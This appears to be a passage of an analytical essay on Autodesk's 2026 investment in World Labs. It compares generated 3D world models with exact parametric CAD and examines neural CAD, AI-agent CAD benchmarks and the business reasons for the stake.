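A mesh is easier to edit. A 3D artist could cut a 900 mm hole in a generated wall in a few minutes, and that would be enough for a game. But the mesh may be too coarse to show many of the details of a door frame, which are smaller than its triangles. Marble's textured mesh has 600,000 triangles. Spread evenly over the walls, floor and ceiling of an empty room 5 metres by 4 metres and 2.5 metres high, each would have sides of about 18 mm. Furniture would use some of the triangles and make the rest larger.

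The user could also ask the model in words to redraw the scene with a wider doorway. The result might look better than either manual edit, but the new doorway could be 870 mm or 940 mm wide, and the model might change something else too.

### Why converting splats to a mesh doesn't recover the design

Converting an exact model to a mesh is routine. Fusion does it whenever it draws a design on the screen, and Autodesk's *2026 Release Notes* (2026) describe improvements to that step. The reverse is much harder because the converter must supply information that the splats don't contain.

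The converter must first decide where each surface is, even though splats have no definite edges. If a splat has an opacity of 0.9 at its centre and the converter puts the surface where the opacity drops to 0.5, the bell-curve formula places the surface 1.08 widths from the centre. With a cutoff of 0.3, the surface is 1.48 widths out. For a splat with a width of 10 mm, the two surfaces are 4 mm apart. Real converters reduce this problem by combining many splats and viewpoints, but they still have to choose where a soft edge ends.

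The result is a mesh. To convert it to a B-rep, the software has to find groups of triangles that seem to belong to one flat or curved face and fit an exact surface to each group. Fitting a surface to many points averages out most of the random error. If the points on one side of a door frame are each off by about 5 mm at random, averaging 2,500 of them reduces the error to about 5/√2500, or 0.1 mm. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the points share. If the whole scene is 1 percent too large, an 800 mm doorway still measures 808 mm. The shape alone also doesn't show whether the designer wanted 800, 808 or 810 mm.

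Recovering a parametric model is harder still, even from perfect geometry. Suppose a scanner measured the steel plate without any error. The designer might have placed the hole halfway along the plate, 50 mm from the left end, or 50 mm from the right end. All three rules give the same plate until someone changes its length. If the designer moves the right end to make the plate 120 mm long, the hole should be 60 mm from the left end under the first rule, 50 mm under the second, and 70 mm under the third. Measuring the original plate can't show which rule is right. Software can only guess from what designers usually do, and a person has to check the guess.

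Autodesk's experience suggests how hard this is. Its researchers have worked for nearly seven years on recovering the sequence of CAD commands behind a shape, Haley said in an interview that Day published in mid-2026. Haley said the method does "quite well" on most shapes with simple geometry but can have trouble with complex surfaces, such as those made by sweeping a profile along a curved path. Haley gave no success rate. The industry has no shared benchmark for AI models that generate CAD, as Haley acknowledges, so customers can't easily compare Autodesk's results with anyone else's.

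For buildings, the software also has to work out what each object is. *Autodesk shows its AI hand* (Corke, 2025) reports that Autodesk's scanning program, ReCap Pro, could already turn laser scans into meshes divided into segments, and that Autodesk was about to test a version that recognises objects in scans. Object recognition would help a great deal with renovations, but a "door" label doesn't give the door's fire rating or show that its width should match the other doors in the corridor.

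Some parts of a building are hidden from view. Autodesk and the engineering firm Arcadis have tested AI that predicts the pipes, insulation and damage inside existing walls. It uses floor plans, thermal images and radio-frequency scans as well as scans of the surfaces. If a world model learns only from ordinary camera images, anything it generates inside the walls would be a guess.

### Autodesk's neural CAD

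Autodesk's own technology, neural CAD, generates CAD geometry directly, without first creating splats or meshes. Autodesk announced it on 16 September 2025 at Autodesk University, its annual customer conference, five months before the World Labs investment.

Autodesk set up an AI research lab in 2018. In May 2024 it presented Project Bernini, a research model that generated 3D shapes from text, pictures or clouds of measured points. Day writes that Bernini learned from about 10 million shapes, most of them public. It produced simple meshes, which Corke says were poorly suited to further work in CAD. So Autodesk had already run into the limits of meshes when it invested in World Labs.

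Neural CAD models come in two families. "Neural CAD for geometry" is for products designed in Fusion, and it outputs B-reps, the sequence of commands for making them, or both. In 2025 it came in two versions, which Tonya Custis, Autodesk's senior director of AI research, described to Corke. One generates a whole object from a text prompt and works best on curved products. The other handles more block-like shapes, accepts sketches and text, and can continue a design that someone has begun, much like autocomplete. On stage, Haley showed the software producing several versions of a power drill.

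"Neural CAD for buildings" works in Forma, Autodesk's cloud software for building projects. An architect starts with a massing model, which shows only the building's overall shape, and the AI fills in floor plans, columns, cores (the shafts for stairs and lifts) and grid lines. If the architect changes the outer shape, the AI recalculates the interior. The architect can also lock a hallway and let the AI rearrange everything else. The output has labelled walls, doors and columns, so it is much closer to a BIM than anything Marble exports. In 2025 the tool worked at LoD 200, an industry level of detail at which parts have approximate sizes and positions.

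Training data was a major obstacle because there is no large public collection of professional CAD models to learn from. Autodesk told Corke that it used artificial examples, many produced by simulation or automated design software, and customer data in the later stages of training. It also paid designers to make especially complete models. Customers often leave out dimensions and rules that they don't need for building the object, but an AI model needs them to learn design intent.

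Haley told Day that Autodesk trains some of the models on aggregated customer designs with identifying details removed, and that customers can opt out of advanced AI features for a project or a whole account. During development, Autodesk checks the shapes that some models generate against existing designs to avoid giving one customer's distinctive design to another.

Autodesk says neural CAD could automate up to 80–90 percent of routine design tasks. This forecast depends heavily on what counts as routine, and the accompanying demonstrations used software that had not yet reached beta testing. When later asked whether neural CAD could guarantee precision, Haley said that perfect precision was "not yet there". Autodesk therefore passes the AI's output to a conventional parametric engine, which repairs faults, brings some measurements within tolerance and lets the designer fix the rest.

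That combination makes sense to me as an engineering approach, but it also limits what the engine can guarantee.

It can close a small gap between two faces or turn an angle of 89.8 degrees into a right angle, but it can't detect whether the AI put a hole in the wrong place.

### What Autodesk had released by late 2026

When Autodesk announced neural CAD, Haley wrote in *Reimagine CAD with Autodesk's New AI Tech* (2025) that it would arrive in Forma and Fusion the following year. By late 2026, customers had only a small part of it.

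The oldest piece is AutoConstrain, which Autodesk added to Fusion in early 2025, before it used the name neural CAD. AutoConstrain suggests the dimensions and rules that should control a flat sketch. This is a small version of the problem with the hole in the plate, and the designer can reject a bad suggestion. Fusion's September 2026 update added a way to apply AutoConstrain when finishing a sketch.

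For buildings, Autodesk has released Building Layout Explorer, which generates floor plans from a massing model. The experimental feature is open only to commercial users of Forma Site Design who store their data in the United States. Autodesk warns that some outputs will be more useful than others. In a June 2026 article, Haley still described the feature as "expected soon", so it probably came out in the middle of that year or later.

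The most ambitious part, turning a prompt into an editable product, seems to have taken longer. In February, Graham (2026) wrote in *Fusion Roadmap 2026* that Autodesk was still "working toward" it. In mid-2026, Haley described the command-sequence feature as something customers would get later. Fusion's release notes for September and October list no tool that generates a whole model from a prompt.

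Fusion users did get another kind of AI, a chatbot called Autodesk Assistant that can operate the software. It has access to almost all of Fusion's functions, according to DEVELOP3D's *Autodesk announces updates to AI expansion*. It turns requests into ordinary Fusion commands. Haley is sceptical of this method for complicated shapes, and compares a language model that writes CAD commands to a plumber who has read every book on plumbing but never touched a pipe. But the method has a practical advantage, because the parametric engine carries out the commands and makes a 900 mm dimension exactly 900 mm.

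AEC Magazine called Autodesk's neural CAD efforts "narrowly scoped" in its report on the World Labs deal. That was still a fair description at the end of the year.

### Which tasks need repeatable results

Janesh Moorjani, Autodesk's chief financial officer, said in mid-2026 that if 100 people gave an AI model the same instruction, they would get 100 different answers. His point was that design work needs repeatable results.

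This description of generative models is mostly right. A model like Atlas starts from random noise, and different noise leads to a different picture. But a developer can make the model start from the same noise every time, and 100 people using the same model, settings and hardware could then get the same answer. That answer wouldn't necessarily be correct, and a small change to the wording of the prompt could still change the whole result. In a parametric model, changing a door affects only the parts that depend on it.

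People also give different answers to the same instruction. If a client asked 100 architects for a small library with plenty of daylight, the client would get 100 different libraries, and nobody would call this a fault, because the instruction leaves most of the design open. If the client asked them to widen a doorway to 900 mm, all the competent ones should produce the same width. Whether a task needs one repeatable answer therefore depends largely on how much the instruction leaves undecided.

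By this test, Moorjani's objection is strong for calculations and for changes to an agreed design. Two engineers who calculate the load on the same beam by the same method should get the same number. Contractors bidding for a job need the same count of doors, and a factory needs the thousandth bracket to match the first. A building inspector must be able to trace a dimension on a drawing back to the model.

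Small error rates compound quickly over many edits. Anagnost told the 2025 conference that the company wanted Autodesk Assistant to give users what they want "99.99 something percent" of the time, Corke reports. Suppose the rate is exactly 99.99 percent and a hospital project needs 1,000 edits. If errors are independent, the chance that every edit is right is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. At 99 percent per edit, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Large projects would still need automatic checks and human review.

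The objection is much weaker for early concepts, where designers want variety. Autodesk's *The evolution of creative expression* (2025) argues that tools for this stage should let people explore ideas quickly, even rough ones. Building Layout Explorer would be less useful if it gave an architect only one floor plan. Anagnost has said that Autodesk isn't trying to "create an answer" with AI, and wants professionals to compare options and take responsibility for the final choice. Once an architect has chosen a layout, it has to stay fixed while everyone else works on it. The architect can keep it fixed by saving it as a parametric model and not running the generator again.

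Film sets can work in a similar way. If a director needs a ruined castle behind the actors, many castles would do, and it hardly matters whether a wall is 2.9 or 3.1 metres high. The castle has to look the same from shot to shot, but a saved splat scene provides that. If carpenters have to build part of the castle in a studio, they need exact dimensions, so someone will have to draw that part in CAD.

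## Autodesk's reasons for investing, and the objections

Anagnost's announcement gives Autodesk's reasons for investing in general terms. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Language models alone do not serve design and construction well.
2. World models can supply the grasp of space and physics that language models lack.
3. Autodesk's knowledge of geometry and of its customers' work can shape research on world models.
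4. A stake in an outside lab is a better route to this technology than building it, licensing it or buying the whole company.

Anagnost stated most of this openly. He wrote in Autodesk's post that designers need AI that understands "space, structure, materials, physics, and time". In a Fox television interview, *Autodesk invests in physical AI and 3D modeling with World Labs*, he said that language models are important but that AI for real-world work must also react to physical changes. He only implied that a minority stake is the best route. He compared the investment with other companies' spending on ever-larger models, but not with a licence or a takeover.

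### Language models and CAD software

The claim that language models weren't enough was easy to defend in early 2026, and Autodesk's own researchers soon produced good evidence for it. For *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) recorded ten professional designers asking for changes to 3D models in Fusion. Most of the requests were videos in which the designers talked, pointed with the mouse and sometimes drew on the screen. AI models and a second human designer then tried to carry out the 192 requests. The AI models wrote scripts for a CAD library, looked at the results and could try again. Other experts accepted 78 percent of the second designer's edits but only 25 percent of those by GPT 5.2, the best AI model in the test.

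Those models were out of date by the autumn. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, gave newer AI agents 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. An agent is an AI system that can operate software and respond to what happens. Each agent had to save an editable parametric model, and a separate program gave the model one score for its shape, *g*, and another for its dimensions, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The score for most tasks was

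2*gs* / (*g* + *s*)

which is low if either part is low. Two agents got every listed dimension of a forked connector right but earned only 0.42, because their shapes scored 0.265.

The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61 percent overall and 85 percent on parts it had to rebuild from engineering drawings. With Opus 5, which Anthropic had released only that July, Claude Code had averaged 63 percent on the same drawings. Agents did much worse when they had to create a part from a written description and then modify it. The best average was 44 percent, and no system scored anything on five of the 30 tasks. Some of these low scores reflect strict marking. A volume that is 1 percent off gets no credit for volume, and a correct shape can lose marks if the agent divided its surface into different faces.

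Professional projects also pass through several programs. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks from a collection covering 26 engineering programs. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 44.7 out of 100 overall, 45.1 in CAD and 35.8 in BIM. When a task required carrying a design from one program to another, only 6 of 168 runs succeeded. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale on import. On four of these tasks, the agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs when they could choose their own software and steps, compared with none in the original version. So they could do some of the engineering but usually failed at the handovers, and a building project has many handovers between architects, engineers and contractors.

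Agents do worse still when they have to use a CAD program with a screen and mouse. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CADWorld*, found that the best of seven agents completed 17.5 percent of 200 FreeCAD tasks, while a human expert completed 87 percent. These agents used older models than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. In a smaller trial, Dong and colleagues let agents work from a command line instead. Those agents failed most often by producing files with the wrong internal structure, because their scripts built shapes that engineers could not edit.

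By November, Autodesk was reporting that AI in Revit had cut the time needed to produce drawings by more than 90 percent in its tests, according to CFi.CN's *欧特克AI提效90% 上调2027指引* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's quarterly results. Including the time people spent reviewing the drawings, the saving was still more than 50 percent. A set of drawings that used to take ten hours would now take about one hour to produce and up to four to check, so most of the remaining work would be review.

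Autodesk's premise is therefore still true, but mainly because of the word "alone". Agents made progress in 2026 by working through CAD software, which supplied the exact geometry. The systems in these tests were general-purpose models, many of which can read drawings as well as text, and none needed a world model like Marble. If language models are weak at design, one remedy is to connect them to better design tools, which Autodesk was already doing with Autodesk Assistant. Autodesk needs a separate argument for investing in World Labs.

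### World models and structural design

World Labs writes that world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface, while language models learn the statistical structure of text. A world model should therefore capture details about rooms and objects that people rarely write down.

AEC Magazine found the research direction credible but wrote that the distance from Marble's scenes to AI that helps a structural engineer design "remains considerable". It advised readers to treat the investment as a long-term bet.

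A simple beam shows why the distance is so large. If a beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, it sags in the middle by

δ = 5*wL*⁴ / (384*EI*)

Here *w* is the load per metre, *L* is the span, *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the size and shape of the beam's cross-section. A picture can give a rough idea of *L* and *I*, but much less of *E*, because paint can hide the material. Steel is about 19 times as stiff as ordinary softwood, so a solid softwood beam sags about 19 times as far as a solid steel beam with the same dimensions and load. The load isn't visible either, since it depends on what people will put on the floor above.

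This calculation also magnifies errors in length because it raises the span to the fourth power. If a reconstruction makes the span 2.5 percent too long, the predicted sag will be about 10 percent too high (1.025⁴ ≈ 1.10).

An engineer who knows the right values can already calculate the sag reliably with ordinary engineering software, without a world model. This weakens Autodesk's claim that world models would supply a missing grasp of physics. The main thing design software lacks is AI that proposes good designs for those calculations to check. A world model might help with that, but only if it learned about materials, loads and connections as well as appearance.

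The case is stronger for work on things that already exist. Lalith Subramanian, an Autodesk vice president, told Construction Dive that AI that can reason in 3D would help with inspection, recording existing conditions and tracking progress on building sites. A system can tell from site photographs that a wall is missing without knowing its exact length. Construction robots also need to recognise spaces and obstacles, and investors were already funding robotics. FieldAI, which makes AI for robots, had raised $405 million the year before.

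Generated scenes that need no engineering also have a market. DEVELOP3D's *Autodesk bets $200 million on World Labs’ AI* reported that customers used Marble mainly for visual effects and games. Autodesk could use such a model in Maya long before one is ready for Revit, but media and entertainment bring in less than 5 percent of its revenue.

### Autodesk's influence on the research

Autodesk has knowledge that World Labs would find hard to get elsewhere. On its *Artificial Intelligence* web page, Autodesk ranks its own AI lab as the world's leading publisher of peer-reviewed research on generative models trained for CAD geometry. neuralCAD-Edit is a good example of what the lab can do. For it, Perrett and colleagues collected 28 hours of professional edits, including the commands the designers used and the state of the model along the way. A world-model lab could use this data to learn how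 designers describe a change and what work they consider acceptable.

But the same example shows that Autodesk doesn't need a stake in a lab to influence it. Perrett and colleagues released the data publicly, so World Labs' competitors can use it too. A stake helps only if it gets Autodesk something more, such as early conversations about what World Labs should train its next model to do.

Those conversations probably gave Autodesk limited influence over the company. Autodesk probably owned a few percent of World Labs, and other investors had their own priorities. AMD wrote that it wanted models that go "beyond seeing to doing", and described a path to interactive 3D creation, physical AI and large-scale simulation. Some of this overlapped with Autodesk's interests, but AMD also wanted the models to run well on its processors. Nvidia sells competing processors as well as software for training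 robots. Autodesk was the investor most likely to ask for dimensions, materials and editable parts, but it had no obvious way to insist on them if they conflicted with work on robots or faster graphics.

An investor usually has the most bargaining power before it pays. Autodesk supplied a fifth of the new money in the February round, which may have given it a strong position in the negotiations. Its influence after the deal would depend on the contract terms it secured, or on World Labs wanting more from it later, such as data or customers.

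World Labs' public work gives little sign of Autodesk's influence. The posts in its *Research & Insights* between March and early September 2026 are about 3D formats, streaming splats to web browsers, kinds of world model, training robots and the launch of Atlas. This is only weak evidence against such influence, because advice can be private and research takes time. The work on robots could also reflect the interests of several investors, including Autodesk. Autodesk also had little time to influence World Labs' research, because AMD's takeover in November put it under a single owner.

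### Building, licensing and buying

Autodesk could have put the $200 million into its own research. The sum was about 12 percent of what it spent on research and development each year. But a world model needs different data and skills from neural CAD, and hiring a team comparable to World Labs' would have been difficult. World Labs had also raised about $1.23 billion in total, six times what Autodesk paid. For a company unsure whether the technology would suit its customers, a stake was a fairly cheap way to follow its development.

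Licensing would have been cheaper still, at least for products. Fenestra uses Marble through the public API without any reported investment in World Labs. Autodesk could have tested Marble in Maya the same way and switched to a competitor if a better model appeared. A standard licence doesn't offer a say in future research, so the argument for a stake depends heavily on how much Autodesk could influence World Labs.

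Three months later, on 28 May 2026, Autodesk agreed to buy MaintainX outright for $3.6 billion in cash, 18 times its investment in World Labs. MaintainX's software helps companies manage the maintenance of factories, buildings and equipment. SiliconANGLE's *Autodesk to acquire MaintainX for $3.6 billion in push into operations* (2026) called the deal the largest acquisition in Autodesk's history.

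MaintainX expected more than $135 million in annual recurring revenue for 2026, with growth above 50 percent, according to AEC Magazine's *Autodesk buys MaintainX for $3.6bn*. The $3.6 billion price is about 27 times that revenue, which is high for a maintenance software company. Autodesk also wanted MaintainX's data. MaintainX's customers record inspections, repairs and each machine's history, and Autodesk hopes to use such records for what it calls "system-level AI", which would connect a design with how the finished object performs over its life. For example, if a certain pump fails every two years, the system could warn an engineer who is about to specify the same pump for a new building.

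MaintainX added almost $33 million to Autodesk's revenue in its first quarter after the acquisition, CFi.CN reported. World Labs had no revenue at the end of 2025. Even at the $5 billion valuation in press reports, buying it would have cost more than MaintainX did, or about 70 percent of Autodesk's yearly revenue. It made sense for Autodesk to buy a company with customers and useful records, and to take only a small share of a research lab whose results were uncertain.

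But the comparison also suggests that Autodesk's commitment is limited. When it wanted data and a product to build into its own business, it bought the whole company. With World Labs, it capped its possible loss at $200 million and accepted that someone else might end up controlling the research.

### The stake as a hedge

A less flattering explanation is that the investment is a hedge against losing subscriptions. If AI can generate a 3D environment from a sentence, some customers may need fewer people to model environments by hand, and fewer subscriptions to the software those people use. A stake in World Labs would give Autodesk a share of the gains if that happened.

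Anagnost presented the investment differently, saying that AI should expand what people can make "rather than replace them". AEC Magazine, Architosh and DEVELOP3D did not call it a hedge in their reports on the deal. The idea that it is a hedge is an inference from how other people describe and sell World Labs' technology.

Contrary Research makes the clearest argument that World Labs threatens manual 3D work. Its profile says that the company automates the modelling, texturing and assembly of whole environments, and that manual methods can no longer keep up with demand. It lists games, visual effects, robot simulation and digital twins as markets, and Autodesk sells software for several of these. Architosh noted that Interior AI, a tool built on Marble's API, advertised itself with the line "Fire your interior designer", though the slogan isn't evidence that anyone has lost work. Architosh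 disliked the line and thought Autodesk held the opposite view, that AI should complement professionals.

The stake is small as a purely financial hedge. If generated worlds cost Autodesk a tenth of its media and entertainment revenue, or about $33 million a year, the stake would have to rise by a sixth to offset one year's loss. If the damage spread to architecture and construction, a tenth of that revenue would be about $358 million a year, and the stake would have to almost triple to offset it. The hedge would also work only if World Labs itself succeeded. Another company's world model could take Autodesk's customers and lower the value of its World Labs shares at the same time.

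Autodesk may have valued early knowledge of the technology more than the shares. It could learn from World Labs' researchers which modelling jobs were likely to disappear and change its own products in time. Autodesk's public explanation doesn't rule this out, and a company can sincerely want to help designers while also protecting itself.

AI agents may be a more immediate threat to Autodesk than generated scenes. If one designer with several agents can do the work of three, a customer may cancel two subscriptions even though it uses Autodesk's software as much as before. Autodesk plans to charge for more AI and agent tools through Fusion packages and Flex, its pay-per-use scheme, CFi.CN reported. This is a more direct defence than its World Labs shares, because customers would pay for the work that agents do even if fewer people used the software.

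### World Labs' case for 3D tools

On 3 March 2026, two weeks after the funding announcement, World Labs published *3D as code*, an essay that points to a better future for companies like Autodesk. *3D as code* argues that 3D formats will become a medium for space that people and machines can both read and change, as program code is for software.

World Labs thinks that world models should produce 3D scenes that people can open in familiar software, edit and run through a simulation, rather than only generate one video frame after another. It compares generating frames to asking a language model to sort a million numbers directly, which would probably lead to mistakes. A better method is to have the model write a sorting program, which gives the same result each time and which people can inspect, test, fix and reuse.

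On this view, generated worlds would increase demand for 3D tools, because people would have many more scenes to correct and combine. World Labs lists CAD tools among the programs that could use its models' output, and compares simulation engines to the chips that run code. This contradicts the idea that a world model would simply replace the software.

World Labs had an interest in saying this because Autodesk had just invested in the company, but the argument is still good. Design work requires repeatable results, so customers have a strong reason to keep their designs in stable files instead of regenerating them each time. Autodesk applies the same reasoning when it uses a conventional engine to correct neural CAD's output.

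The comparison with code is weak for today's generated 3D. Programmers can change one line of a program because its names and structure show what each part does. A splat scene has no named parts or rules, so it is closer to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people find hard to read. Marble's splats and meshes also contain no design constraints, although the essay says that designers could "adjust constraints" in a generated scene. World Labs would need to generate something closer to a parametric model for the comparison to work for engineering.

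A format can also survive even if fewer people work in it. AI models write code in the same programming languages as people, but they can still reduce how much code people write. Similarly, 3D files could remain essential while agents do most of the modelling. Autodesk could do well then if it charges for use, but its customers might employ fewer modellers.

### Job cuts, share prices and a rival's choice

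Autodesk made the investment during a tense period. On 22 January, it announced that it would cut about 1,000 jobs. The company wanted to move spending to its cloud platform and AI, according to Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026). These facts do not establish that Autodesk replaced employees with AI, or that the layoffs paid for World Labs.

Neither conclusion has much support. Schnitger Corp's *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff* (2026), an analyst's reading of the company's official filing, notes that the filing does not give AI as a reason for the job cuts. Thacker's *Autodesk lays off a further 1,000 staff* (2026) reports that Anagnost told employees the cuts were not "an effort to replace people with AI". He described them as the end of a two-year reorganisation of sales and marketing. They were still Autodesk's second round of layoffs in less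 than a year, and they came while its revenue was growing.

The dates also make it unlikely that the layoffs funded the stake. Autodesk had probably paid World Labs by the end of January. The layoffs would cost $135 million to $160 million, mostly for severance and benefits, and Autodesk expected to pay most of that in the following financial year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Autodesk to Cut About 7% of Staff Amid Sales Reorganization Push* (2026). The savings would come later. The layoffs and the investment may still reflect the same shift in priorities.

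Investors were uneasy as well. Reuters reported that Autodesk's shares had fallen 13 percent in the first three weeks of 2026, and they rose more than 3 percent on the news of the layoffs. The pressure on software companies persisted in November. *Autodesk Beats Forecasts and Lifts Its Outlook* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Autodesk's shares slipped about 3.6 percent in after-hours trading even though quarterly revenue had risen 17 percent to $2.16 billion. A well-known AI partner could help Anagnost persuade shareholders that Autodesk had a plan. That gives him a motive to publicise the deal, but it doesn't show that he made it for publicity.

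On 3 February, fifteen days before Autodesk's announcement, its competitor Dassault Systèmes (2026) announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia. Dassault makes the CAD programs SolidWorks and CATIA, and sells "virtual twins", which are digital models that simulate how a product, factory or living organ behaves. The partners said they would combine virtual twins with Nvidia's computing infrastructure and open AI models to create "industry World Models".

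The two design companies used the term "world model" for rather different things. World Labs uses pictures to generate places that look right. Dassault and Nvidia promised physics-based models validated by scientists for biology, materials science, engineering and manufacturing, according to NVIDIA's *Everything Will Be Represented in a Virtual Twin*. That sounds closer to what a structural engineer needs, although in February it was a plan rather than a tested product.

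Dassault's approach also centres on its own simulation technology and uses Nvidia for computing power and general models. Autodesk went to a young lab for research it did not have. Dassault kept more control over how its models would be used, while Autodesk gained a share in any rise in World Labs' value. Nvidia benefited from both arrangements, as Dassault's partner and as a World Labs shareholder. Autodesk was therefore sharing its new research partner with a company that was helping one of its main rivals.

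### Autodesk's "different path"

Anagnost also claimed that the investment differed from most AI spending. He contrasted World Labs with ever-larger models and huge data centres, and said its work would follow human needs and domain expertise "rather than scale alone".

World Labs is enthusiastic about scale. In *3D as code*, it credits the rapid growth of AI hardware with making "memory- and compute-hungry techniques" such as Gaussian splatting practical. Older 3D software had to simplify its scenes to save memory, and World Labs expects newer chips to let people generate and store far larger ones. This passage is more about making and displaying worlds than training models, so it doesn't show how much computing power World Labs uses for training. But it is hard to read as a case for less compute-intensive AI.

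The company's approach to building models supports the same conclusion. World Labs trained Atlas as a general model on many kinds of data, and two of the largest AI chipmakers invested in World Labs alongside Autodesk.

Anagnost's wording is consistent with all of this, because "rather than scale alone" does not rule out a great deal of scale. It would also describe almost any AI lab that consults experts in its target field. Autodesk's own neural CAD fits the description better, since Autodesk paid designers to make models for training it.

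## What the two companies planned to do together

Anagnost did not name any task in his announcement that Autodesk and World Labs would work on together. Daron Green, Autodesk's chief scientist, told TechCrunch the same day that the partnership was at an early stage and would start with film, television and games. Each company might use the other's models, but the deal did not include sharing data.

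SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026), citing TechCrunch, added that Autodesk might build World Labs' models into its engineering and design tools. On Fox, Anagnost talked about design, construction and manufacturing, not just entertainment.

Each company's products could use the other's models. An artist in Maya might type a description of a street, which Maya would send to Marble to generate a backdrop. Or someone in Marble might click on a blurry generated chair, and neural CAD would replace it with one that a furniture maker could edit. These examples illustrate what Green's remark could mean, but neither company had promised such a feature.

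Leaving out data sharing makes the deal easier for Autodesk's customers to accept, because an engineering firm that lets Autodesk train on its designs has not agreed to let a start-up do the same. But World Labs would then not get a large collection of professional designs with their dimensions and editing history, which is what it most lacks. Autodesk would provide only its public data and conversations with its researchers.

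The restriction covers the two companies' own data. Marble is an online service, so customers still send World Labs any design they upload to it.

### From a generated office to a designed desk

In one of Green's examples, a user generates an office layout with a world model and then designs a desk for it in Autodesk's software. Green was describing a possibility, but a patient user could try most of it with the exports Marble offered in 2026.

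The user describes the office in words or draws its walls in Chisel, and Marble generates a splat scene. Designing a desk that fits the room requires surfaces to work around, so the user needs to transfer the room as a mesh. Marble exports meshes as GLB files, a common format that holds a 3D model and its textures together. World Labs' *Mesh export* gives a typical size of 100 to 200 megabytes for a high-quality textured mesh and 3 to 4 megabytes for the rough collider mesh.

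The mesh will probably need some cleaning. World Labs warns of holes, uneven surfaces and floating blobs, especially around thin structures and anything transparent or reflective. An office with glass partitions and thin chair legs is therefore a fairly hard case.

The office may also appear upside down in another 3D program, because Marble measures height downwards by default and many 3D programs measure it upwards. To correct this, World Labs tells users to multiply the second and third coordinates of every point by −1, so a lamp at (1, −2, 3) moves to (1, 2, −3). A later update removes this step by letting users choose the coordinate system when they export, according to *World Labs Releases Marble Update*.

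Then the user has to set the scale. Splat scenes that a program requests through Marble's API come in arbitrary units, and World Labs supplies a factor for converting them to metres. Suppose the gap between two pillars is 0.8 units and the factor is 2.5. The gap is then 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 metres, and a 1.8-metre desk fits. If the factor is 12 percent too high, the gap is really 1.79 metres and the desk doesn't fit.

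That error matters only if the office exists. An invented office has no true width, so the designer can decide that the space is 2 metres wide.

Finally, the designer brings the mesh into Fusion, converting it to another format if necessary, and draws the desk beside it. The mesh preserves the room's rough arrangement and, if it has textures, its colours. The generated desk is only part of the room's surface, so the designer has to build the desk from scratch, with its exact dimensions, joints and materials. If the client likes the whole layout, an architect also has to rebuild the walls and doors in Revit.

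The world model mostly contributes a picture to react to, which can be useful early in a project, when a client can't say what they want until they see it. But Autodesk already had Building Layout Explorer to generate floor plans, which are much closer to what an architect needs next. A world model would add the look of the place: the light, the finishes and the view from a chair.

### From a designed object to a generated setting

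Green's other example goes in the opposite direction, with a user designing an object in Autodesk's software and placing it in a setting that a world model has generated. A furniture company might want to show its new desk in a law firm, a school and a converted warehouse without photographing it in any of them.

There are two ways to do this with World Labs' tools, and they treat the desk very differently.

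The safer way is to keep the desk and the setting separate. The designer exports a mesh copy of the desk as an FBX or GLB file and opens it alongside Marble's splat scene in a program that can display both. The original stays editable in Fusion, and the copy is accurate enough for a picture. An artist then has to match the lighting by hand, because the splats' colours already include the light in the generated room. A desk lit from the left looks wrong in a room with its window on the right. The desk also needs to cast a shadow on the floor, or it will seem to float.

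The other way is to upload the desk to Chisel and have Marble generate the room around it. The user first scales the desk and places a camera where the view should begin, according to World Labs' *Chisel basics*.

This is quicker, and the lighting should match because Marble draws everything at the same time. But Marble uses the uploaded model as a guide, so the desk in the finished world is a new version of it, and small details are likely to disappear. Marble's panorama for each world is 2,560 pixels wide and covers 360 degrees, or about 7 pixels per degree. A 5 mm groove seen from 4 metres away would be half a pixel wide. That hardly matters for an early mood picture, but a manufacturer can't advertise a desk that differs from the one it sells.

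I think placing a designed object in a generated setting is the better use of the two technologies, as long as the object stays separate from the setting. The exact geometry stays in CAD, and the world model supplies only the surroundings, whose measurements nobody will check. The world model has to do more in the office example, because the designer has to build on what it generated.

### Why entertainment came first

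Film and game studios care more about how a set looks than about its exact dimensions, and they already use the kinds of data that World Labs' models handle. Artists build sets and characters as meshes in Maya and 3ds Max, and plan shots by moving a virtual camera along a path. A studio could add a generated backdrop to that work without changing much else, while a structural engineer would have to rebuild the backdrop before using it.

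Autodesk's entertainment software was moving in a similar direction in 2026. Its July announcements for 3ds Max, Maya and Flow included Gaussian splats along with AI animation and rendering tools, according to Dean's *Autodesk has a big plan for the future of 3D* (2026). In August Autodesk updated Flow Studio, its AI tool for film-makers, adding a 2D workspace where users connect steps for generating images and video, and new controls for directing a 3D scene (Beier 2026, *Autodesk Flow Studio adds 3D Editor and Canvas*). Film-makers want this control because writing a new prompt for each shot tends to produce a slightly different room each time.

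World Labs reports that the film-maker Tim Simmons got around this problem by using a Marble world as the set for *Alarm*, a 48-second film.

A television production gives a better idea of how a professional team might use it. For *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*, a series on Paramount+ and CBS, the production company Promise recreated ten historic crime scenes that no longer existed. World Labs' *From Archive to Production* (2026) describes how Marble turned archive photographs, some restored with AI assistance, into 3D environments. Artists refined and extended these, then prepared them for virtual production, in which a crew films actors with a digital set, often on a large screen behind them.

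World Labs says Marble was one step in an established process and did not replace the rest. The case also shows why invented detail is less of a problem in television than in construction. If an archive photograph shows only one side of a room, an invented far side is good enough for most viewers, but not for a court reconstructing the crime.

However, Autodesk earns so little from entertainment, where the companies planned to start, that even a very successful tool for film sets would barely change its results. Autodesk would also learn little from that success about whether world models can help with buildings or machines, because designing a film set doesn't involve the hardest parts of designing either.

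World Labs was putting more effort into robotics. SiliconANGLE noted that when the February round closed, the company was advertising for an engineer to work on software that helps robots map and navigate unfamiliar places. In July it bought SceniX to advance its robotics work. Autodesk's software is also used to program industrial robots, so this work had some connection to Autodesk's interests, though it was a different starting point from film and games.

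### A robotics case with a time saving

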